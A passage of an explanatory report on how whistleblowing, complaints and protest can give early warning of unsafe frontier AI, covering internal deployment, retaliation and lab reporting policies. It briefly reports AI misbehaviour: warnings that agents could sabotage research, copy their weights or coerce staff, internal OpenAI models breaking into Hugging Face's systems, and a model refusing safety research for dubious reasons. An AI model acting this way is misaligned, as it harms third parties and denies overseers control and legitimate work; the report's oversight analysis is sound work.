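# Protest, public complaints and whistleblowing as early warning of unsafe AI development

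## What counts as an early warning, and who can see inside an AI lab

An early warning is information about a hazard that reaches someone who can act on it before serious harm happens. Much of this information comes from instruments, and from inspectors and engineers whose job is to look for trouble. Some comes from people without that job, such as a worker who tells an inspector that a test record is false, a patient who reports a side effect, or residents who march on a factory. Warnings from such people have a long and mixed record in nuclear power, medicines, vehicles and weapons programmes. The record in artificial intelligence is short, and giving warning is harder because much of the danger can arise where no member of the public is present.

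Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as requiring large amounts of data and computing power and serving as the base for a wide variety of later applications. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model can write text and code. More recent models can also work as agents, taking actions on a computer for hours with little supervision.

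These dangers can arise before a product launch. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an agent working inside a lab could sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, so tests that a lab runs just before release come too late to catch it. METR pointed out that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything, and that a lab working in secret exposes the public to risks people don't know about and haven't agreed to.

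In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced AI systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be used anywhere else. In early 2025 this was mostly a prediction, but there are now examples of models kept inside companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a model that OpenAI used only internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has also described a model that its staff use heavily and that it has no plans to release.

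### Hazards, time and exposure

A hazard is a condition that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has done so yet. A corroded pipe is a hazard even before it bursts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI news that uses a similar pair of labels, "incident" and "hazard". Some of its entries cover models that nobody outside the company can use, as in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026).

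Lead time is the time between a warning and either the harm it concerned or official recognition of the hazard. Both end points are needed, because a hazard removed in time causes no harm to count from. They can give very different lead times for the same case, since officials sometimes recognise a hazard only after it has hurt people. Lead times in AI may be short. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the gap before that breach at weeks. For some hazards there may be hardly any lead time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 treats the difficulty of getting early warning signs of a threat as a reason to concentrate on prevention instead.

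Public exposure is the degree to which outsiders can observe an activity, be affected by it, or put pressure on it. These three roughly rise and fall together for a consumer product, but not for an internal model, which a lab trains, tests or uses itself without releasing it. Outsiders can observe almost nothing about an internal model, yet it can still affect them, as Hugging Face found. They can boycott the lab's public products, but they would first need to know that there was something to object to.

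Two kinds of oversight reduce exposure further. Closed governance is oversight by a state or agency that keeps its information and decisions from the public. Private governance consists of rules that companies set and enforce themselves, or through bodies they fund or contract with. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview calls the company's policy on catastrophic risk a "voluntary framework", which makes it a clear example of private governance. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, but its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

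*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that California's frontier AI law requires labs to send the state confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. The company judges its own risk, the state reads a summary, and the public sees neither the judgement nor the evidence. An outsider who suspects a problem therefore cannot tell whether the authorities already know about it.

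### Who speaks, and to whom

Employee disclosure, or whistleblowing, is a current or former worker's report of a hazard or wrongdoing to the employer, an authority or the public. It ranges from routine internal reports to a former employee talking to a newspaper. Anthropic says its staff regularly report odd model behaviour through a thumbs-down button and internal chat channels, most often in the first days with a new model. Employees may see evidence that outsiders can't, such as test results, logs and the arguments in meetings where someone decided to proceed despite objections.

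A public complaint is a report by a user, neighbour, victim or other outsider about something they experienced or observed. The person who complains usually sees an effect and has to guess at the cause. Complaints go first to the company and, if that fails, to a regulator, a court or a journalist. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives users an email address for safety problems and employees a separate whistleblowing policy. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a public system for reporting adverse events, like those in other industries, to track harms after a model is in use, which means it would start to work only at release.

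Public mobilisation is collective action by outsiders, such as marches, petitions, boycotts, ballot measures and interventions in official hearings. Participants mostly know only what has been published and what they have experienced themselves. They address legislators, company leaders and other citizens, and rely on the number of people taking part rather than on the kind of evidence an employee can provide.

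External evaluators are independent organisations, such as METR, that a lab allows to examine its models or records. They can see a lot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's own reasoning about risk and asked for better surveys of how its staff use models. But evaluators get this access only by invitation, and a lab can usually choose not to give it.

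### Four steps from hazard to action

A warning has to go through the same four steps in every channel: someone notices the hazard, someone speaks up, someone able to act receives the warning and believes it, and that person acts.

Even people inside a lab often find it hard to notice problems. In early 2026 an AI monitor at Anthropic flagged about 10,000 items a week in the staff's use of the company's coding tool. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. A human therefore notices only what several layers of software pass along, though this may be a sensible use of the researcher's time. Plainer gaps occur too. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

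Employees who report a concern risk retaliation, which is any penalty their employer imposes because they reported it, from dismissal to the loss of shares. Users and neighbours mostly don't face this risk, which is one reason to value their complaints even when they know less than employees do.

Warnings are hard to believe because some are false alarms, where the hazard proves absent or negligible. Anyone who receives many warnings has to choose which to take seriously. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate model failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. A company probably has to make choices like this, but the first sign of an unfamiliar hazard may look like one of those failures.

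Finally, the person who believes the warning needs to have and keep the power to act on it. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's safety advisory group. A warning can also lead to action without outside help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model and built new safeguards after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed.

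The chance that a hazard leads to action is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the step before it has succeeded. Then about 41% of hazards lead to action (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A law that perfectly protected people who speak up would raise the second figure to 100%, but the total to only 51%. If the chance of noticing a hazard is 1%, the total cannot exceed 1%, however much the other steps improve. Members of the public probably have less than a 1% chance of noticing a hazard in an internal model.

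### Detection and amplification

Warnings can serve two purposes, detection and amplification. Detection means telling people who can act something they did not know. Amplification means getting them to pay attention to a fact that was already available. A technician who tells a regulator about a concealed crack is detecting a problem as far as the regulator is concerned, even if others already knew. If the regulator had already described the crack in its annual report, ten thousand people marching about it would be amplifying a known problem.

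Whether a warning counts as detection or amplification depends on who is supposed to act. Suppose a lab's managers know that a model has escaped its test environment, and an employee tells the state. This is detection for the state but not for the managers, who already knew, though the disclosure may well change what they do. A fact in a public file that nobody has opened is a borderline case. Bringing it to attention counts as amplification, because an official could have looked it up.

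Distinguishing detection from amplification matters for giving credit. If a newspaper reveals a hazard in May and a protest follows in June, a history that records only the protest and the later reform will wrongly credit the protesters with discovering the hazard. Amplification is still valuable, because many known hazards go unattended for lack of pressure on people who already have the facts. But when nobody outside a lab has the facts, as with most internal models, someone has to detect the hazard before others can amplify the warning.

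### Who can see a model at each stage

A model passes through roughly four stages, and the set of people who could detect a hazard changes at each.

| Stage | What happens | Who can notice a hazard | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Computers adjust the weights; staff save and examine snapshots | Researchers and engineers on the project; to a small degree, contract workers who rate or attack the model's answers | Nothing |
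| Internal testing | Testers look for dangerous abilities and behaviour | The lab's testers; external evaluators and government testers, if the lab admits them | Nothing until the lab publishes results |
| Internal use | Staff put the model to work on code, research and training data | Employees who use it or read the monitoring logs; occasionally an external evaluator | Nothing, barring a leak or an accident that reaches outside systems |
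| Release | Customers and the public use the model | Users, independent researchers, journalists, competitors and people whom its use harms, as well as staff | The model's behaviour, but not the lab's records or internal versions |

The stages of testing and deployment overlap in practice. Anthropic reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours, then opened it to internal use on 24 February 2026, before finishing its evaluation. The public learned of the model about a month later through a data leak reported by Fortune (2026). In April, Anthropic published the model's system card and gave a small number of partners access. In the weeks before the leak, nearly everyone who could have raised a concern about the model either worked for Anthropic or had access with its permission.

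Giving outsiders early access helps. Testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in safety research. Anthropic learned of the problem before release and acknowledges that it had not identified it itself. The same risk report shows how much a lab relies on the public after release. Even in settings it does not monitor, Anthropic expects to hear about a significant fraction of the most consequential incidents from the users they affect, but an internal model has no such users to report them.

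Even after a model is released, a customer who chats with it learns little about what less restricted versions do on the lab's own servers. Kwon and Casper describe how labs run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and how internal systems may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed whenever it does sensitive work inside the lab, even if the public can also use it. They want labs to disclose, among other things, how long such models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access.

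People living near a chemical plant or a power station can smell a leak or hear a siren, and they have a reason to complain because they breathe the air. They can't detect every hazard, since radiation has no smell and a worn valve isn't visible through a fence, but they know that the plant exists and roughly what it does. People living near a data centre may object to its noise or water use, but they can't tell what the model inside is doing from anything they can hear or measure from the road.

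Official inspectors can catch some of what neighbours miss. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at the plants, with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they start testing. A regulator of AI labs has no comparable access and cannot reliably find out for itself which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because a regulator needs information from labs to oversee them but would already need oversight powers to compel the labs to provide it.

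## Why employees speak or stay silent, and what happens to a concern inside the company

Regulators who can't observe a lab directly depend on insiders, most of whom are employees. The clearest data on how often employees reveal hidden problems comes from corporate fraud, because lawsuits and investigations leave records.

### How much insiders detect

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each large fraud at a US company between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find who had first exposed it. This was sometimes not the person the press called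 the whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

In 152 of the 216 cases, the fraud came to light through someone outside the company's management and internal controls. Dyck and colleagues credit employees with 17% of those 152, more than any other group. In a 2007 draft, they had put the employees' share at 19%. Both figures may be too low, because some of the journalists credited with a revelation may have had a private tip from someone inside the company. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, account for 14.5%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, and auditors for 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices this sort of fraud, accounts for about 7%.

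*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, suggests a much bigger role for insiders. It covers 2,402 fraud cases that examiners around the world investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%.

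The 17% and the 43% aren't directly comparable, because the 43% includes tips from customers, suppliers and others. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips account for about 24% of cases, which closes most of the apparent gap. The 24% is a rough estimate, because the categories of tipster overlap and some of the anonymous tipsters (14% of tips) were presumably employees too.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the kind of fraud, though the older study also excluded frauds that companies caught themselves. ACFE counts cases in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources, with a median loss of $104,000. The company is the victim, so its managers usually want to hear about it. The older study covered frauds on shareholders, with a median of $34 million in settlements and fines, and an employee who reported one was often accusing the people who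 ran the company. An AI researcher who thinks that managers have rushed a safety test is more like the employee reporting fraud on shareholders.

Fraud is still an imperfect guide to safety hazards. The person committing a fraud always knows about it, and Dyck and colleagues doubt that many frauds happen without the knowledge of several employees. A hazard in an AI model may be unknown to everyone at the company, or known only as an odd test result with several possible explanations. Fraud is also illegal, so an employee who finds it can point to a rule, whereas a reckless training run may break no law. People usually discover fraud after the damage has begun. The typical case in the ACFE survey had run for 12 months, a delay that would be too long for early warning of a dangerous model. Both studies contain only frauds that somebody discovered, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction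 of all frauds insiders reveal.

The explanation for the employees' share applies to AI companies better than the share itself. Employees come across evidence during their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. For example, an employee at Northeast Utilities discovered management's misbehaviour while trying to maintain operational safety standards. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. This disadvantage disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest cases, perhaps because a big enough scandal justifies a long investigation. But a journalist investigating a public company can work from its published accounts and share price, and there is no comparable public record for an internal AI model.

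### The decision to report

An employee who has noticed a hazard still has to decide whether to say so. A simple model of the decision is that a person reports if

(chance of effect × value placed on it) > (chance of retaliation × loss) + other costs.

The value on the left can include the harm that the report would prevent, a clear conscience and any financial reward. The other costs include time, stress and strained friendships. The chance of effect is the extra chance that this report creates. It may be small if three colleagues have already reported the same thing, though a fourth report can make the first three easier to believe.

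Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher holds $2 million in company shares and thinks there is a 30% chance of losing them if she reports a concern. Her expected loss is $600,000. If the law would restore 70% of what she lost, she would risk losing $600,000 instead of $2 million, and her expected loss would fall to $180,000. Suppose she also thinks her report has a 20% chance of changing anything. Ignoring any other harm she might suffer, she will report only if she values that change at more than $3 million without the law, or $900,000 with it.

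If the chance that a report has an effect doubled to 40%, both thresholds would halve. A company that visibly acts on reports should therefore receive more of them, even if it treats the people who make them no better.

The calculation counts a 30% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $600,000, but most people whose savings are mostly in one company's shares would consider the gamble worse. It also leaves out delay. Three of the rewarded lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues examined took between five and ten years, and a legal remedy that takes five years does little to help someone who has mortgage payments to make in the meantime.

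Evidence from fraud supports the left side of the model. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample and 14% of the frauds in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical an industry's companies were, though industries can differ in other ways. Frivolous suits were no more common in healthcare.

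*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a cleaner test by studying appeals-court decisions that made whistleblower rewards more generous. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, which it would be unlikely to do if the extra suits were worthless.

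Researchers have done less work on the chance that speaking up will have an effect. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that employees often don't know that regulators run whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that a regulator would investigate their tip. In either case, the left side of the inequality is close to zero, so no amount of protection on the right side will help much.

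### Does fear of losing a job keep people quiet?

In the fraud study, 82% of the named employees said that they were fired, left under duress or had their duties significantly changed because they spoke up. The sample is small. By the paper's detailed count, ten of the 27 employees had a hidden identity, so the figure represents about 14 people out of 17, and it rests on their own allegations. Many who spoke up said that they wouldn't do it again. But as Dyck and colleagues point out, these employees had decided that speaking was worth the consequences, and those who stayed silent may well have had more to lose.

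Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether fear of losing a job affects safety complaints by using large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less painful without changing how dangerous the workplace is. Complaints rose when benefits did, as the model predicts. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints had substance. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor employee relations and weak internal controls, as one would expect if fear of retaliation had been holding the complaints back.

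A working-paper version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed such a law. If the estimate is right, workers withhold about 27% of the complaints they would make if their jobs were safe (0.369 ÷ 1.369), which is a serious loss of information for a regulator. The estimate also suggests that fear of dismissal isn't the main thing keeping workers quiet, since if that fear prevented nine complaints in ten, removing it would multiply complaints tenfold.

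Protecting workers from retaliation seems to reduce injuries. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially in US states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. It attributes 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to this rule. Some of the reduction may come from the compensation claims, which give employers a reason to prevent accidents even if no one blows the whistle.

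Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the whistleblower protections that Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. This may be because their sample covered only about two years of the new law, or because a ban on firing whistleblowers doesn't help them find new work. The lawyer for a whistleblower at Xerox said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

Job prospects elsewhere also affect whether people make other kinds of complaint. Dahl and Knepper compared formal charges of sexual harassment with anonymous Google searches on the subject. During the Great Recession, when new jobs were scarce, searches rose sharply relative to charges, which suggests that more people were putting up with harassment without reporting it. Skilled AI researchers may hesitate to speak out even though they have plenty of job offers, because only a handful of companies train frontier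 models, and a researcher who wants to keep doing that work has to avoid alarming many of them.

### Resigning instead of speaking

People with good job offers have the easier option of leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can exit, by quitting or taking their business elsewhere, or use voice, by complaining and trying to change it. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first.

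Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that competition had made things worse in one respect, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. The state covered the railway's losses, so losing these customers put little financial pressure on it to improve.

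A lab can lose its critics in the same way. Suppose four people on a team of twenty are seriously worried about a model, and three of them resign. Their replacements are probably less worried on average, because they chose to join knowing roughly what the lab does. Managers now hear fewer objections and could easily conclude that things have improved, even though the hazard has not changed. The people who left no longer see test results or logs, and what they know goes out of date quickly when a lab produces new models every few months.

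Hirschman thought exit could sometimes be useful. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more force, particularly when the employee is hard to replace, and a person who has left may speak more freely. Jack Poulson, a Google researcher, spent about a month asking for explanations of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was planning for China. He then resigned and campaigned against it in public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, credits him with helping to end the project.

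For a resignation to work as a warning, though, the person who resigns has to be able to talk about it afterwards.

### What AI lab staff stand to lose

Staff at AI labs often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. According to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), shares often make up most of a technology worker's pay, and employees accept a lower starting salary in the hope that the shares will one day be worth a lot. Shares "vest" when the employee has worked long enough to earn them.

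In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested shares. Piper's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, adds that the restriction lasted for life and that even acknowledging it was a violation. According to a LessWrong forum post cited by AIWI, more than 500 former employees were under such agreements, and only five had been publicly confirmed as released.

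Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked losing about $2 million in vested shares. That was 85% of his family's net worth, and losing it would have left them with around $350,000. In the model's terms, the loss was about the same as in the invented example above, but the chance of it must have looked much higher than 30%, because the company's own documents spelled out the penalty. His refusal, which he first described on LessWrong, helped bring the agreements to public attention.

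Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. If he is right about the shares, nobody who refused to sign would have lost anything. But people decide based on the risk they perceive, and employees who had already signed weren't free to discuss the agreement with those who were about to. A threat can therefore keep people quiet for years even if the company never carries it out.

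OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a 2025 survey that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit what people say in public, but they exempt reports made inside the company or to regulators.

Foreign researchers who speak up may risk their right to stay in the country as well as their income. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), a study of workplace safety, links immigration enforcement to fewer complaints and less safe workplaces. This is weak evidence about AI labs, because workers who fear a raid are in a very different position from well-paid engineers, but in both cases the possibility of having to leave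 the country gives people more to lose by complaining.

### Anonymity and leak tracing

Employees can reduce the chance of retaliation by staying anonymous. In the year to February 2026, AIWI identified 16 cases in which insiders at AI and other big technology companies spoke anonymously through journalists. Its collection of named whistleblowers from these industries covers a much longer period but lists only six people.

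An employee who reports anonymously faces retaliation only if the employer identifies them and then punishes them. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if punished, and the chance of punishment after being identified is 50%. If the chance of being identified is 10%, the researcher's expected loss is $100,000. If better tracing raises that chance to 60%, the expected loss rises to $600,000, even though the company is no more likely to punish someone it identifies.

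OpenAI reportedly has a better way to trace leaks. Its security staff feed news articles about the company's internal affairs into a custom version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relies on a February 2026 report in The Information. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

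A company with valuable secrets has legitimate reasons to look for leaks, and some leaks have nothing to do with safety. But checking who had access to a file can identify a person who disclosed a hazard as easily as one who sold a trade secret. It works best when few people had access. If eight people read the memo about an alarming test result, whoever disclosed it has little anonymity, and the most sensitive work on internal models tends to have the fewest readers.

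Employees also learn from what happens to their colleagues. Anyone at OpenAI considering a disclosure today will think of the company's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

### What happens to a concern inside the company

Most people who report something start inside the company. In the ACFE survey, 32% of those who went to a person rather than a formal channel went first to their direct supervisor, the most common choice. All six named technology whistleblowers in AIWI's collection tried internal channels before going outside. AIWI picked people who eventually went outside, so the collection can't show how often internal reporting works, but it suggests that companies often get the first chance to act.

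Reporting a concern to a supervisor is convenient, but the supervisor may have made the decision that the employee is worried about. A good system therefore offers another route, ideally one that reaches the board without passing through senior management. The company should then acknowledge the report, because an employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is investigating the concern, has rejected it or never read it, and so doesn't know when it would be reasonable to go elsewhere.

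Concerns are harder to investigate in an AI lab than in most companies. To judge whether a model's strange behaviour during training is dangerous, an investigator needs to understand the training, and the people who understand it best usually work on the project. A lawyer from the compliance department would be more independent but might not be able to follow the evidence.

After the investigation, the company gives the employee feedback. If the concern was mistaken, a proper explanation may settle it, and if the company fixed something, the employee learns that speaking up had an effect. Colleagues hear about it too, and revise their own estimates of how likely speaking up is to have an effect. If the company gives no feedback, employees will think it ignores problems, even if it fixes all of them.

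An appeal gives the company a second chance to catch a hazard that the first investigator wrongly dismissed. Suppose investigators wrongly dismiss 30% of real hazards. If every dismissed employee concern were appealed, and the second reviewer had the same error rate but erred independently, the company would miss only 9%. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because some employees wouldn't appeal and the second reviewer would share some of the first one's blind spots.

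Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines, according to the largest study of the question, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). The study used records of nearly two million reports, on matters from harassment and theft to accounting and workplace safety, at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often managers reviewed them.

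*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. The effects are given per standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ from the average.

| Change associated with one standard deviation more use of the system | Following year | Following three years |
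|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These differences are modest for the number of lawsuits and fairly large for their cost. Reports may let managers deal with trouble while it is still small. But this is only an association, and good management could produce both more reports and fewer, less expensive lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance, or with more signs of manipulated accounts, used their systems less. The records also came from a company that sells reporting systems and so has an interest in the result. And lawsuits are a rough measure of hazard, since a lab could avoid them for years while its internal models grew more dangerous.

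The study does undermine the common idea that few reports mean few problems. In an article for NAVEX, a vendor of internal reporting systems, Stubben and Welch describe executives whose stated goal was to have no reports. A company can easily achieve that by not telling staff that the system exists. An AI lab's board should probably worry more if a thousand employees report no safety concerns than if they report fifty.

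### What the labs' policies promise

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored eight AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on about thirty criteria in five groups.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
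| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, Google scored 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, and the differences between them are too small to mean anything. Meta scored 2.2, xAI 1.0, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written decent rules about how to submit a concern and what subjects it may cover, including breaches of their own safety frameworks, but very little about what happens after a concern is submitted. All eight companies scored zero for confirming receipt within seven days and for a right to appeal. For telling the employee the state of the investigation within three months, Google scored 2 and the others zero. (Both time limits match those in the European Union's whistleblowing directive.)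 No company promised to keep checking for retaliation for a year after an investigation ended.

Anthropic and Google scored 10 on who their policies protect, and OpenAI scored 3. In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI listed current employees and contractors among those its policy protects from retaliation, but not former employees. A company can't fire someone who has already left, but the exit agreements showed that it can still threaten their shares.

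The scores measure documents, so they don't show how many concerns employees raised, how long investigations took or whether anything changed as a result. They may not fully reflect the companies' rules either. One company told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, with a right to go to regulators if it misses a deadline. It still scored zero for seven-day acknowledgement, as every company did, perhaps because the institute couldn't confirm the claim in a written policy. At the time, according to the institute, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy.

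The zeros for DeepSeek and Z.ai may also reflect a lack of public information. The institute found no public policy at either company, and Z.ai skipped that part of the survey. Their employees may have no channel for raising concerns, or one that outsiders don't know about.

A high score can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for confidentiality and anonymous reporting about three months before news broke of its leak-tracing tool. The tool reportedly targets leaks to the press, not internal reports, so it doesn't strictly contradict the score. But an employee deciding whether to trust an anonymous web form will think about what the company's security team could reconstruct from her messages, and the score can't reflect that.

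Some of this has changed since November 2025. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported, so the scores for feedback are probably out of date for the American labs. Anthropic had told the institute that it would soon publish more, and its list of voluntary commitments mentions a separate whistleblowing policy for employees. A written right of appeal would be a bigger change, since it would let an employee challenge the company's decision on a concern.

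Even a well-run reporting channel can't make anyone act on its findings. At a lab whose leaders can override its safety advisers, as OpenAI's can, an employee who raises a concern about a training run might get a prompt acknowledgement, a competent investigation and a full explanation, and the run might still go ahead.

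## Reports to regulators and the laws that protect them

An employee who can't get a concern addressed inside the company can report it to a public authority. Whether this helps depends on what the authority can do with the report and whether the law protects the employee. The American nuclear industry has had a system for such reports for decades, and its regulator publishes enough information to show how it works in practice.

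### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants in the United States. It uses the word "allegation" for any unproven claim that something is improper or inadequate in the activities it regulates. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, a worker or member of the public can phone a hotline, send an email or letter, or talk to an NRC employee, who must promptly pass the concern to an Allegation Coordinator.

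People can report concerns to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) anonymously. The agency would still like a name because its staff may need more details and can't send their findings to someone they can't identify, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*. In 2024, for example, the NRC couldn't evaluate an anonymous report that workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to raise concerns, because the report was too vague.

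If the person does give a name, only NRC staff who need it can see it, and officials discussing the case generally don't use it. By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator gave Tokyo Electric the name of the man who had reported the company. A court order or freedom of information law can still force the NRC to release a name, and an employee who alleges retaliation has to give up confidentiality, because the NRC can't investigate a dismissal without revealing who was dismissed.

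The coordinator then convenes a review board. The board can order an inspection or investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the plant's owner to look into it, or decide that no action is needed. If the concern is urgent, the NRC immediately asks the owner to investigate and fix the problem. For simpler concerns, it aims to finish within six months, and it then tells the person what it concluded.

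The NRC can take enforcement action against an employer that retaliates, but it can't give back an employee's job or lost pay. For that, the employee has to file a separate complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days.

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations, down from 268 the year before. Each typically contains one to three concerns. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel factories and hospitals. The figures for 2024 were lower, at 18% and 39%, though some cases were still open. An agency that gets fewer than 300 allegations a year can review all of them, even if it confirms only about a fifth of the reactor concerns.

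Retaliation was among the most common subjects. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation claims from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

The number of allegations can be informative even when the individual claims fail. The NRC compares each plant's count of reports from workers and anonymous sources with the national median, which was three in 2024. It looks more closely at a two-reactor plant if the count is more than three times the median. The Saint Lucie plant in Florida went from four such reports in 2023 to 20 in 2024. An inspection team interviewed 12 people from four departments and found that they felt free to raise concerns. A second team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers because of how senior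 managers had behaved.

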